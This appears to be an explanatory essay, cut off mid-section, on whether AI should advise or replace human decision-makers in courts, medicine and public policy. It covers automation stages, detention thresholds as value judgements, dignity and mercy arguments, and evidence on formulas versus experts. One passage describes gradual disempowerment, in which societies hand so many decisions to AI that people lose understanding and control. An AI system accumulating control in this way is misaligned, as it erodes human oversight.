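# Should AI Assist or Replace Human Judgement Where Human Values Are at Stake?

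## How a machine can enter a human decision

Courts, hospitals, armies and public agencies make decisions that depend on values as well as facts. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial needs an estimate of how likely the defendant is to commit a crime if released. The judge must also weigh that risk against the harm of jailing someone who would have done nothing. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now advise the people who make such decisions or decide in their place. Researchers have argued since the 1950s about which role a machine should have.

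The machines used in these decisions range from statistical formulas to language models. Many courts in the United States use a risk score, a number that a formula computes from recorded facts about a person to estimate the chance of a bad outcome. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, found that most of these scores appear to rest on classical statistics rather than machine learning. Language models are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and write in ordinary language. A user can ask a language model how risky a release would be, and can just as easily ask whether a detention would be fair.

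### The stages of a decision

Engineers first described automation with a single scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank gave it ten levels, from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined this in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by splitting the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to any degree, independently of the others.

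In a pretrial case, software can pull the defendant's record out of court and police databases, or a clerk can do it by hand. A formula can turn the record into a risk score. A machine might then list the options that the law allows, recommend one, issue a release order that takes effect unless a judge stops it, or issue the order with no judge involved. Software can then notify the jail and send the defendant the court date. A court could automate everything except the choice of whether to release the defendant, or it could have clerks collect the facts by hand and let a machine make that choice.

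Medicine already divides these stages between people. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) describe how a radiologist examines an image and tells a physician what it probably shows, and the physician then plans the treatment. A machine that reads scans takes over the radiologist's analysis, but the physician still chooses the treatment. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) recommends that hospitals set the degree of automation for each stage according to how ready that task is for it.

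The stages affect one another, however. Parasuraman and his co-authors warned that automation changes what people do as well as taking work away. A judge with a risk score must also decide how far to trust it when it conflicts with an impression formed in the courtroom.

### Augmentation and replacement

Augmentation means using a machine to inform or support a person who still makes the decision. Replacement means using a machine's output as the decision, with no person deciding the individual case. A court could automate every other stage and still be practising augmentation, as long as a judge decided every case. People often call such an arrangement a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, or can change, what the machine proposes.

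British law draws a similar line. Under *Automated decision-making* (ADM), a section of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, explains what that phrase requires in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A person must be involved before the decision takes effect, understand the system, look at the relevant facts, and have the authority to change the outcome. This must happen in every case, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count either. For example, a manager who reviews clocking-in records and then warns an employee about lateness has made the decision. But if an algorithm sets a factory worker's pay for each shift and nobody reviews the result, the decision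 is automated.

The guidance has to be this detailed because a person can have the right to decide and still have little influence on what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives economists' standard account of how this happens among people. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate. But a superior who knows little about the options risks choosing something worse, so she does better to approve the subordinate's proposal if their aims are similar enough. Suppose the superior learns enough to judge for herself in 20% of cases, and the subordinate independently learns enough to make a sound proposal in 90%. The subordinate then controls the outcome in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of cases without having the right to decide any of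 them. Overload and urgency both increase that share.

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) puts a machine in the role of a subordinate. The human decision-maker is responsible for many kinds of case and judges each kind less well the more kinds he or she watches. The best policy is to concentrate on the cases where judgement matters most and let the machine's prediction determine the rest, including some where human review would have improved the result. The machine gains real authority because attention is scarce, even though nobody in the model is lazy or careless. It gains more when high-stakes cases become more common, because the person then watches a narrower range of cases.

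*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), involved such a gap between the right to decide and control over the result. A lender had refused a loan to a German applicant after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant would lack legal protection, because the bank would have to explain a score it did not understand and the agency would have no duty to explain it. The ruling concerns data protection and does not make every influential score a decision for all purposes,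 but it does show that giving a person the formal final say is weak evidence that a system assists human judgement rather than replacing it.

### Prediction and value judgement

A prediction is an estimate of a fact not yet known, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date. A value judgement is about what matters and how much. In their 2019 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. The bank would refuse the payment if it knew it was fraudulent and approve it if it knew it was honest. Because it does not know, it needs a prediction of how likely fraud is. It also needs to make a value judgement about how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief, which it cannot get from the probability of fraud.

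The judge's problem has the same form. Let p be the chance that the defendant will commit a crime if released. A false positive is acting against a harm that would not have happened, in this case by detaining someone who would have committed no crime. A false negative is failing to act against a harm that does happen, in this case by releasing someone who then commits a crime. We assign a loss of 1 to a false negative and L to a false positive, so L measures how bad a needless detention is compared with a release followed by a crime. The two correct outcomes have a loss of 0.

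If the judge detains, the detention is needless with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If the judge releases, a crime follows with probability p, and the expected cost is p. Detention therefore has the lower expected cost when p is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (1 + L).

The table applies this rule to a defendant with a 60% chance of committing a crime.

| Cost of a needless detention (L) | Threshold for detention | Expected cost of detaining | Expected cost of releasing | Decision |
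|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.60 | Detain |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Detain |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.60 | Release |

All three rows use the same prediction. A judge who thinks a needless detention is three times as bad as a release followed by a crime should release the defendant, while a judge who thinks it is a third as bad should order detention. Even if they agreed on every fact in the file and knew the 60% was exactly right, they would still disagree about what to do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the difference between lenient and strict judges partly as a preference for one type of error over the other.

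The formula simplifies by treating all crimes as equally bad and assuming that detention prevents them. It also leaves out the harm of detaining someone who would have committed a crime. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) counts every detention as a harm, needless or not. If preventing a crime then counts for twice as much as a detention, the judge should detain at a risk of 50% or more. If only needless detentions count as harms, the same two-to-one ratio gives a threshold of 33%. So people have to decide which outcomes count as harms before they can decide how much weight to give each one.

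They may also disagree about whether the same weight should apply to everybody. *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020) uses the same threshold formula for pretrial detention but allows the loss from a needless detention to differ between groups, which can give the groups different thresholds. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) adds that detention can do drastic harm to a defendant's family and community, and that a decision-maker may want to give weight to what people deserve, or extra weight to the worst off.

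Values also enter the prediction, though less visibly, because somebody has to choose what the machine predicts. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, many studies of risk scores measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions. These depend partly on how many police there are and where they work, so a score built on arrests may predict them accurately and still be misleading about crime.

### Where the value judgement goes

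A risk formula only produces a probability, so before a machine can decide whether to detain someone, a person must set the threshold at which it acts. A threshold of t implies that L, how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative, equals t/(1 − t). *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) gives two examples. A threshold of 0.33 treats false negatives as twice as bad as false positives, and a threshold of 0.75 treats false positives as three times as bad as false negatives. A programmer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 because it looks neutral is treating the two errors as equally bad.

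Thresholds used in practice can weight one kind of error far more heavily than another. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) cites an American guideline under which doctors should consider a preventive drug for a woman whose predicted risk of invasive breast cancer over five years exceeds 0.0166. If the drug always works, this threshold treats failing to prevent a cancer as about 59 times as bad as treating a woman needlessly. That weighting may well be reasonable, but it is a value judgement, and the guideline panel made it without meeting the patients it affects.

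Replacing a judge with a machine therefore moves the value judgement to whoever sets the threshold, who might be a legislature, a court administrator or the company that sells the software. One advantage is that a published threshold applies to everyone alike and the public can dispute it, whereas judges usually do not disclose how much weight they give to a needless detention. But a single threshold can suit some cases poorly. Dominitz and Manski note that the best threshold depends on what is at stake for the person concerned, yet practitioners commonly use one conventional figure for everyone. They also show that a threshold that would be ideal with a correct prediction model can be a poor choice with a flawed one, so whoever sets it needs to know how the predictions go wrong.

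The same transfer can happen under augmentation. If a judge receives the label "high risk" instead of the 60% figure, someone else has already decided how much risk is high.

A machine could in principle supply the weights too. In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues suggested that a machine might learn to predict human judgement from the occasions on which people step in, if these are common enough. In 2019, however, they assumed that only people could work out how good or bad an outcome would be, which was a natural assumption before language models. A machine that learned to predict human judgement would reproduce the values of the people it learned from, good or bad.

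### Four positions

Four positions have shaped the debate. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that some decisions belong to people, however well a machine might make them. A second position, which draws on the work of the psychologist Paul Meehl, is that decisions should go to whichever of the two, person or machine, makes them better. Those who follow the computing pioneers J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart hold that people and machines should work together, because each can make up for what the other lacks. Sceptics reply that human oversight is often only nominal, so a system described as augmenting human judgement may in practice replace it.

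Some of the disagreement is about facts. The case for combining human and machine judgement is strongest if the two together do better than either alone (synergy), and it weakens if people override the machine mostly when it is right. The sceptics' case depends on how judges and doctors respond to a machine's advice, how often they accept its errors unchecked, and whether they lose their own skill over time. Meehl's followers need a way to measure which decisions are better when values are at stake, and they need to know whether a machine can weigh values well or only predict. Weizenbaum's position could hold even if a machine did both, because it rests on the moral question of whether someone who loses their liberty or a relative to a decision is owed a person who can answer for it.

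## The case for reserving some decisions to people

Weizenbaum came to this position through ELIZA, a chatbot he wrote in the 1960s at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It imitated a psychotherapist who turns a patient's statements into questions. The program picked keywords out of a typed sentence and rearranged the rest using simple rules. Weizenbaum saw it mainly as a parody, but other people took it seriously. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Tasioulas (2023) retells the story that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him for privacy so she could keep talking to the program. Medical journals published articles proposing improved versions for overstretched clinics.

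Weizenbaum was stunned that psychologists could consider giving a substantial part of their work to such a simple program. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he stopped predicting what computers would be able to do and mainly asked "whether there are objectives that are not properly assignable to machines".

His answer draws on a distinction between deciding and choosing, which Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises. Deciding is computation, so a programmer can eventually write a program for it. Choosing comes from judgement, which can take emotions into account and compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers. In the pretrial case, setting the threshold for detention is roughly what he meant by choosing, and checking whether a defendant's risk exceeds it is deciding.

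In a passage that *The Limits of Computation* quotes, Weizenbaum wrote that computers "ought not be given such tasks" as court rulings and psychiatric assessments, though he did not deny that they could produce them. Even their correct decisions, he wrote, would rest "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He also believed that computers would always lack compassion and wisdom, but his objection does not depend on that prediction, which could turn out to be false. The limit he had in mind, he wrote, has "nothing to do with what computers can or cannot be made to do".

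It is less clear what makes a basis unacceptable. In 1972 Weizenbaum wrote that no human is responsible any longer for a machine's output, which leaves people with no ground to challenge it. Later writers have offered several other answers, and better machines would undermine some more than others.

### Reasons that someone can stand behind

When a judge sentences a prisoner to four years instead of two, Tasioulas argues, the judge's reasons help the prisoner understand the sentence, check it against the law, appeal if it is unlawful, and see that the court considered her arguments. A machine-learning system, which finds statistical patterns in past data, may not give her reasons she can use in these ways, because its developers may not know why it produced a result, or the explanation may be too technical for her to follow.

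An explanation can also be clear and accurate and still fail to justify the result. Tasioulas mentions an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture. He also cites Lex Machina, which predicts the outcomes of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. If a court decided cases with such a system, it might have to tell a company that it lost partly because of the firm that represented it, which would explain the decision but would not be a legal reason for it.

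The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a court has authority to bind the parties only if a human judge has written a justification for the particular case and can defend it (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power*, 2026). Under this rule, a machine could summarise the evidence, but the judge's own reasoning would still have to be the legal basis for the decision.

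The legal scholar Huq (2020) gives the most thorough reply in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He examines the possible grounds for such a right and finds none sufficient. He points out that states often act without giving reasons, as is typical when police stop people in the street, trial judges reject objections to evidence, or the US Supreme Court declines to hear appeals. A defendant without legal training may also find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. On Huq's account, machine decisions do have reasons behind them, because people chose what the machine should predict and which data it should learn from. They made those choices before the case arose, which makes it harder to invent respectable reasons afterwards.

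Huq's examples show that officials do not owe people reasons for everything they do. They are weaker evidence that a court may imprison someone without giving reasons, and Huq is willing to suppose that such coercion needs sound cause. The designers' reasons are also general. They can explain why a risk score counts previous arrests, but they cannot address a defendant's argument that her own arrests were mistakes. A more capable machine might be able to address it, since language models can already write a justification in ordinary language that responds to each side's arguments. That justification might not describe how the model reached its result, though a judge's written opinion can have the same fault.

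Better machines could therefore meet much of the demand for reasons. They would still lack what Tasioulas calls answerability, a separate value that requires a person who has committed to those reasons and will answer for them. A judge can make a considered commitment to uphold the law and take direct responsibility for a sentence, whereas the people who design and install a machine have only remote and diffuse responsibility for what it does in a particular case.

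The person affected by a decision may also have reasons to offer against it. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her in error. The mistake came to light only because one person looked into it. Her experience is a reason to think that everyone in her position should have a right to put their case to a human being.

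Huq resists this conclusion, partly because human reviewers introduce errors as well as remove them. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq regards as a very simple algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. He also expects that wealth and education would determine who appeals, and that some people would appeal with false stories that a reviewer could not easily tell from true ones. Where the law limits the relevant facts to a fixed list, new facts cannot change the result. Huq would rather repair the data and audit the whole system, because correcting one file by hand leaves the same fault in place for the next applicant. He concludes that people should have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

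His case is strong where a decision has a right answer, as Taylor's did. It is weaker for value judgements, and he partly concedes this by allowing that someone might legitimately object to a machine deciding a matter of normative reasoning, though because the method was unsuitable rather than inaccurate. He also has in mind decisions that officials make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, which excludes many questions that now go to trial.

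### Being judged by a fellow human

Tasioulas connects human dignity with the ability to step back from one's inclinations, examine them and choose accordingly. He argues that punishment respects this ability because it treats offenders as responsible for what they did, which is why we do not punish small children or animals. He tentatively suggests that full respect also requires a sentencer who is capable of taking responsibility. Such a judge would share the offender's rational abilities and understand the same legal standards, a relationship he calls solidarity. As evidence that this matters to offenders, he cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami. She reports that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm even knowing that the human might make more errors, though she herself would prefer the algorithm.

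Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, also argued against replacing human judges with AI, in *The Daily Telegraph* in June 2026. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he welcomed AI as a way for judges to handle large volumes of material, especially in complex fraud cases. But he argued that it cannot empathise with people, and that a judge's impressions and moral responses matter as well as logic. He added that people will be less willing to accept a decision against them if it seems to come from a machine.

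That last claim is about public attitudes, which can change. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq's article, suggests that the public may in time call for governments to use AI to make decisions. If dignity requires a human judge, it must be for a reason that would still hold if public attitudes changed in this way.

Huq doubts that dignity is a reason to reserve decisions to people. He complains that writers use the word too loosely, citing a 2011 survey that found US Supreme Court justices using it in five different senses. He also thinks that appearing before a person can be humiliating. A welfare applicant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a hurry and may dislike her, whereas a machine would at least be impersonal. He suggests that the wish to talk to a human being might be little more than an aesthetic preference,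 which our children may not share.

Dignity can have a definite meaning in law. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a provision that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances, ruling that it treated people as objects. But officials would have given that order, so leaving a decision to a person does not guarantee respect for dignity.

Tasioulas anticipates the objection that he is comparing machines with ideal judges. He replies that it makes sense to hope for explanation, answerability and solidarity from people, even if they often fail to provide them, but not from AI systems. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise arguments that machines are better decision-makers because humans are flawed. They say such arguments leave out the emotional and moral considerations that are special to decisions about people.

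Hope is a good reason to improve the courts, but it is less help to someone who faces a careless judge today or never gets a hearing. Tasioulas himself cites backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 80 million in Brazil. He also accepts that solidarity can lose most or all of its value where decisions systematically depart from the law or where the law is grossly unjust. The argument from dignity is therefore much stronger where courts listen to the people who come before them.

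Some people object that a machine judges individuals by statistics about others. Huq finds this unconvincing for predictions, since human judges generalise too and designers can give a machine facts about the individual. He sees a difference, however, when a decision assigns responsibility for something in the past, and he explains it with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. Suppose Huq's laptop screensaver shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. While he is out, he believes for that reason that the screen is blue. A friend walks past, looks at the screen and believes the same, but her belief is sensitive to the facts in a way that his is not. If they later learn that the screen was not blue at that moment, Huq's guess was unlucky, whereas something may be wrong with his friend's eyesight.

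If a court convicted people because most people like them were guilty, a defendant's own conduct would make no difference to the verdict, so the threat of punishment would give nobody a reason to obey the law. Huq says that the state, not the defendant, has the interest in deterrence. That seems too narrow, because an innocent person has an interest in a verdict that depends on what she did. But this argument supports using good evidence about the individual, which a machine could also examine.

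### Mercy and discretion

Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, has described an AI judge as "fixed and remorseless, an infernal machine", unable to respond to pleas for mercy. The fear is partly that nobody can list in advance every fact that might justify leniency. This is a fair criticism of a risk score, which can use only the facts its designers put into it, but a weaker one of a language model, which can read a plea that no programmer foresaw. Human discretion can also become rigid. Huq notes that officials who apply a flexible standard such as dangerousness to thousands of cases may end up following fixed rules.

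Tasioulas defends mercy on other grounds. He thinks mercy responds to good reasons for treating people more leniently than they deserve, such as repentance or an abusive upbringing, and that it is neither irrational nor especially hard to codify. A programmer might well get a machine to respond to the same reasons, but the sentence would mean something different. A judge who shows mercy recognises that she could have ended up in the offender's place, and a machine's sentence cannot express that recognition because the machine does not share the human condition.

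Huq replies that mercy is a poor foundation for a right because, by definition, nobody is entitled to it. Mercy is also increasingly scarce in American criminal justice, where both pardons and leniency from juries have declined. If a machine shortened the sentences of repentant offenders more reliably than judges do, insisting on a human judge would make some offenders serve longer so that others could receive mercy from a person. Many offenders would surely prefer the shorter sentence.

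Discretion also leads to inconsistency. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation between judgements "noise". One of their examples is the American asylum system, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, responds that some of what looks like noise may be acceptable. When values conflict and no common scale ranks them, several decisions can be equally reasonable, just as a person choosing a career may have several good options and no best one. He adds that people express and develop their characters by making such choices.

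This is plausible when one judge would give an offender four years and another would give five. It is hard to accept as an account of the asylum figures, unless the two judges saw very different applicants, because a refugee's safety would depend on which judge she got. Tasioulas recognises the problem and says that legal systems must balance freedom of judgement against treating like cases alike, with no guarantee that either should prevail.

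Mercy, then, is a reason for a court to keep a person who can reduce penalties, but it does not obviously require a person to set every penalty. A court could let a judge lower a standard sentence but never raise it. But Huq's worry about appeals would also apply to this arrangement, since the offenders who obtained mercy might be those with the best lawyers.

### Decisions about shared ends

Courts deal with one person at a time, but a community also has to decide what to aim at, and the case for leaving that decision to people is different. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) develop it for scientific research in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They assume for the sake of argument that AI does research better than people, and even that it understands human values perfectly, and then ask why it should not choose the research questions as well.

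Their answer is that people form their values partly by deliberating about them, so an accurate forecast cannot replace deliberation. They compare this with an election. Even if an AI could predict the result with certainty, officials could not announce the winner and cancel the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens having deliberated and voted. Tasioulas similarly argues in his 2022 essay that we value taking part in democratic decisions partly because it affirms our status as free and equal members of a community, and not only because it may lead to better decisions.

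One objection is that few real decisions look like this. Heidari and Mohseni admit that scientists and funders choose most research questions with little input from the people affected, and that human direction can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests. They conclude that institutions should bring more people into the process. A critic could argue that using an AI to gather everyone's preferences now would be more democratic than waiting for a reform that may never come. Heidari and Mohseni welcome such tools as a source of proposals, but they want people to set the standards for judging the proposals, adopt them for reasons they can state, keep real authority to reject them, and do any overriding openly.

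Deliberation also takes time. If AI could find a cure years sooner, people might die while a community discussed its priorities. Heidari and Mohseni would allow doctors to use a tested treatment before anyone understood it, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. They concede that in an extreme emergency people may reasonably put speed first.

Self-government also does not by itself require a human official to decide each case. Citizens could deliberate and vote to hand a whole class of decisions to a machine, much as legislatures already delegate to agencies. If a parliament debated how to weigh needless detentions against crimes and wrote the resulting threshold into law, it would have governed itself even if a machine then applied the threshold to every defendant. Self-government does require that people choose the ends and keep the power to take the delegation back.

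### The effect of many delegations

People can gradually lose the power to take back decisions they have delegated. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that public decisions made with algorithms may lose legitimacy, even if the results are good, when people can no longer understand or take part in how they are made. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, extended the concern to the economy, culture and the state. Governments have some reason to listen to their citizens because they depend on them for work and taxes. If AI came to do most of the work, that reason would weaken, even if no AI tried to seize power.

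People could hand decisions over to AI through a series of sensible steps. A benefits office might let a machine calculate payments, then look for fraud, and later draft new rules, because each change saves money and reduces mistakes. Years later, nobody in the office may understand the system well enough to tell whether the rules are any good. Heidari and Mohseni describe the same danger in science. They argue that a society that can act on the world but no longer understands it cannot recognise its own mistakes, and gradually gives up control to the systems it relies on.

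In his lecture, Tasioulas suggests that people may have a right to live in a society that reserves enough important decisions to humans, and that societies could largely choose which ones. This fits the problem, since the harm comes from the total amount of delegation rather than from any one case. But the proposal leaves open how many decisions are enough, and it gives an official considering one more sensible delegation no clear reason to refuse.

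Huq shares some of the concern. Machine learning needs large amounts of data and computing power, so it is likely to strengthen states and large companies that already have more power than individuals. He also notes that machines make state power easier to use, and that requiring a person to make the decision might keep officials from using it more often, for instance in drone strikes. But he doubts that giving each individual a right to a human decision would do much to limit such power. During half a century of procedural rights for American criminal defendants, he says, the state has readily found other ways to get what it wants. If he is right, the remedy for accumulated delegation is public control over what institutions may automate, and individual appeals would add little.

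### What more capable machines would change

Suppose a machine could explain its decisions clearly, consider every relevant fact and respond to the details of a case as sensitively as an experienced judge. Critics could no longer object that machines are inscrutable or that they cannot deal with the unexpected. The argument from accumulation would become stronger, because every improvement would give institutions another good reason to delegate. The argument from self-government would be largely unaffected, because even if the machine knew exactly what citizens wanted, the citizens would not be making the decision themselves.

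Whether a machine can be answerable is harder to judge, because it depends on the machine's standing in a community as well as its abilities. Heidari and Mohseni observe that communities decide whom to admit as members and whom to hold responsible, and have changed their minds about both before. AI systems currently stake no reputation on their claims, and nobody can sanction them the way a profession sanctions its members. Heidari and Mohseni think it would be hard to deny that standing to future systems if they could take part in the practices by which scientists answer for their claims.

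Pope Leo XIV (2026) rejects this possibility in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address he gave on 30 October. He said that machines are tools and not persons, and that they have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from the inside what love or responsibility means. He warned that granting them rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people to confront a faceless entity. This warning would apply to a very capable machine as much as to a simple one. His account of what machines are is more open to dispute, since someone who believes a future machine could have experiences would not accept it. The same belief would weaken Tasioulas's claim that a machine cannot share the sympathy behind an act of mercy.

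### Which decisions need a person

Tasioulas proposes that the right to a human decision applies most clearly to complex decisions that require balancing different values, where reasonable people could disagree and the result seriously affects someone's interests or rights. Automated traffic lights would not qualify. Serious consequences alone are not enough, because Tasioulas thinks a patient may not mind whether a person or a machine diagnoses her cancer, as long as the diagnosis is accurate. He thinks criminal sentencing is different, even if a machine would be less biased.

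The difference seems to be whether anyone can check the decision against a fact that does not depend on the disputed values. Later tests can show that a diagnosis was wrong, but no test can show that a prison sentence should have been three years instead of four. The legal scholar Tim Wu drew a similar contrast in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, saying that medical diagnosis and driving have relatively objective measures of success and law does not.

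Where such a check exists, insisting on a person can produce worse results. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, used a machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to pressure from residents and went back to relying on human judgement, and it found defective pipes far less often. The residents may have had reasons to distrust the authorities, but whether a pipe is defective is not a question of values.

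The table applies this test to the kinds of decision that writers most often want to reserve, with diagnosis for comparison.

| Decision | Can facts show whether it was right? | What matters besides accuracy | Whose judgement is essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer diagnosis | Largely | Little | Nobody's in particular |
| Choice of treatment | Partly | What the patient wants from life | The patient's |
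| Psychotherapy | Partly | Understanding from another person | The patient's, about whether to have a human therapist |
| Sentencing | Only for the facts of the offence | Blame, mercy and answerability | A judge's |
| Public policy | For its effects but not its aims | Taking part as an equal | That of citizens and their representatives |

The essential person in a treatment decision may be the patient rather than the professional. *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (Weinstein, 2026) describes a retired teacher whose symptom checker had detected an abnormal heart rhythm and favoured an invasive procedure. Weinstein, a surgeon who also works for the AI developer Microsoft, wrote the article with the physician Ogan Gurel. When they talked to the teacher, they learned that she most wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit her grandchildren. Medication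 and monitoring suited those aims better. Weinstein and Gurel estimate that about a quarter of American health spending involves decisions in which patients' preferences significantly affect the outcome.

They conclude that AI cannot address the question of what matters most to a patient, but their example supports a narrower claim. The symptom checker had no information about the grandchildren because its questions did not cover them, and a language model's questions can. The teacher has authority over her own body and plans, and no improvement in AI would change that. A doctor who overrode her wishes would wrong her as much as a machine that did so.

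Psychotherapy, the case that first alarmed Weizenbaum, is less clear than he supposed. If a patient wants another person to understand her, a program that only seems to understand does not give her that, and it deceives her if she does not know it is a program. But a patient may only want to sleep better or stop panicking, and she may have no therapist within reach. If a program helps her and she has chosen it knowingly, it is hard to say who is wronged. Tasioulas similarly remarks that a man who lets a chatbot run his love life might be doing something unromantic or even perverse, but he need not be violating anyone's rights.

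A machine could take over parts of most of these decisions. Tasioulas criticises Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein for treating bail as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. Judges normally also consider how serious the charge is and how detention would affect the accused person's dependants. This criticism does not rule out having a machine make the prediction.

According to Tasioulas, a right to a human decision could impose a duty to let people opt out of an automated decision, a duty to let them appeal to a human, or a duty not to automate the decision at all, whatever the people affected would prefer. The arguments from reasons and dignity mainly support opting out and appealing, because they protect an interest of the person concerned, who might prefer a quick answer from a machine. Justifying a complete ban requires an argument about everyone else, such as how delegating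 many decisions affects self-government. *The right to human decision* reports that political entities with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed such a right in some form, typically as review by a person with the final say.

Leo XIV went further in his October address and said that certain decisions must never be delegated. He then explained that decisions about human life, liberty and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control. These two demands differ slightly. If a machine set every sentence in a court under a judge's close supervision, the court might meet the requirement of control, but it would still be giving a computer the kind of task that Weizenbaum thought no computer should have.

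## The case for letting the better decider decide

The second position starts from the interests of the person the decision affects. Jail before trial takes away a defendant's freedom, makes a guilty verdict more likely and hurts his chances of finding work afterwards. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) reports that it lasts about two months on average in New York City. Suppose a judge jails a man for that long because she overestimates his risk, when an available formula would have estimated it correctly. He spends two months in jail needlessly because the court relied on the judge instead of the formula. On this view, he has a stronger claim to an accurate decision than to a human one.

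The argument depends on a factual premise, that machines sometimes decide better than the people they would replace.

### Formulas against experts

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also treated patients, reviewed the early evidence in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared clinicians, who think over the facts about a person and form a judgement, with statistical methods, which put those facts through a fixed rule such as a table or an equation. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole or a patient would recover from psychosis. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better.

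*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) repeated the comparison between rules and experts with 136 studies. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties. The rules kept their advantage over experienced experts, and experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. An average gain of 10% is modest, but a rule that only matches the experts is still the better choice if it is cheaper and quicker.

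The rules can be very crude. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes examined linear models, which multiply each fact about a case by a weight and add up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Statisticians normally weight the facts in a model to fit past outcomes as closely as possible. Dawes showed that a model could beat human judges even with equal weights, as long as someone had put the facts on a common scale and knew whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. In one of his examples, people used measures of psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois to predict their first-year grades. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Adding up the same measures with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60.

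Dawes accepted that experts have useful knowledge. He described a study in which doctors examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did, so the doctors knew what to look for but were poor at combining it.

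Consistency explains much of the difference. A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while an expert may weigh a previous arrest heavily on Monday and lightly on Tuesday, or respond to an irrelevant detail. These inconsistencies make the expert's predictions less accurate.

Meehl also described the main weakness of formulas, which is that they cannot use a fact that nobody built into them. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and an observer learns that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula. But experts seem to see exceptions where there are none, since if exceptions were common and experts could reliably recognise them, experts would have won more of the comparisons that Grove and colleagues collected.

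All of these studies concern predictions that somebody could later check. They have little bearing on who should choose the threshold for detention or the length of a sentence.

### Noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein turned the point about consistency into a general criticism of institutions in *Noise* (2021). They separate noise from bias, which is an error that a set of judgements has in common, such as overestimating everyone's risk. If we measure errors by their squares, the two add up:

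mean squared error = bias² + noise²

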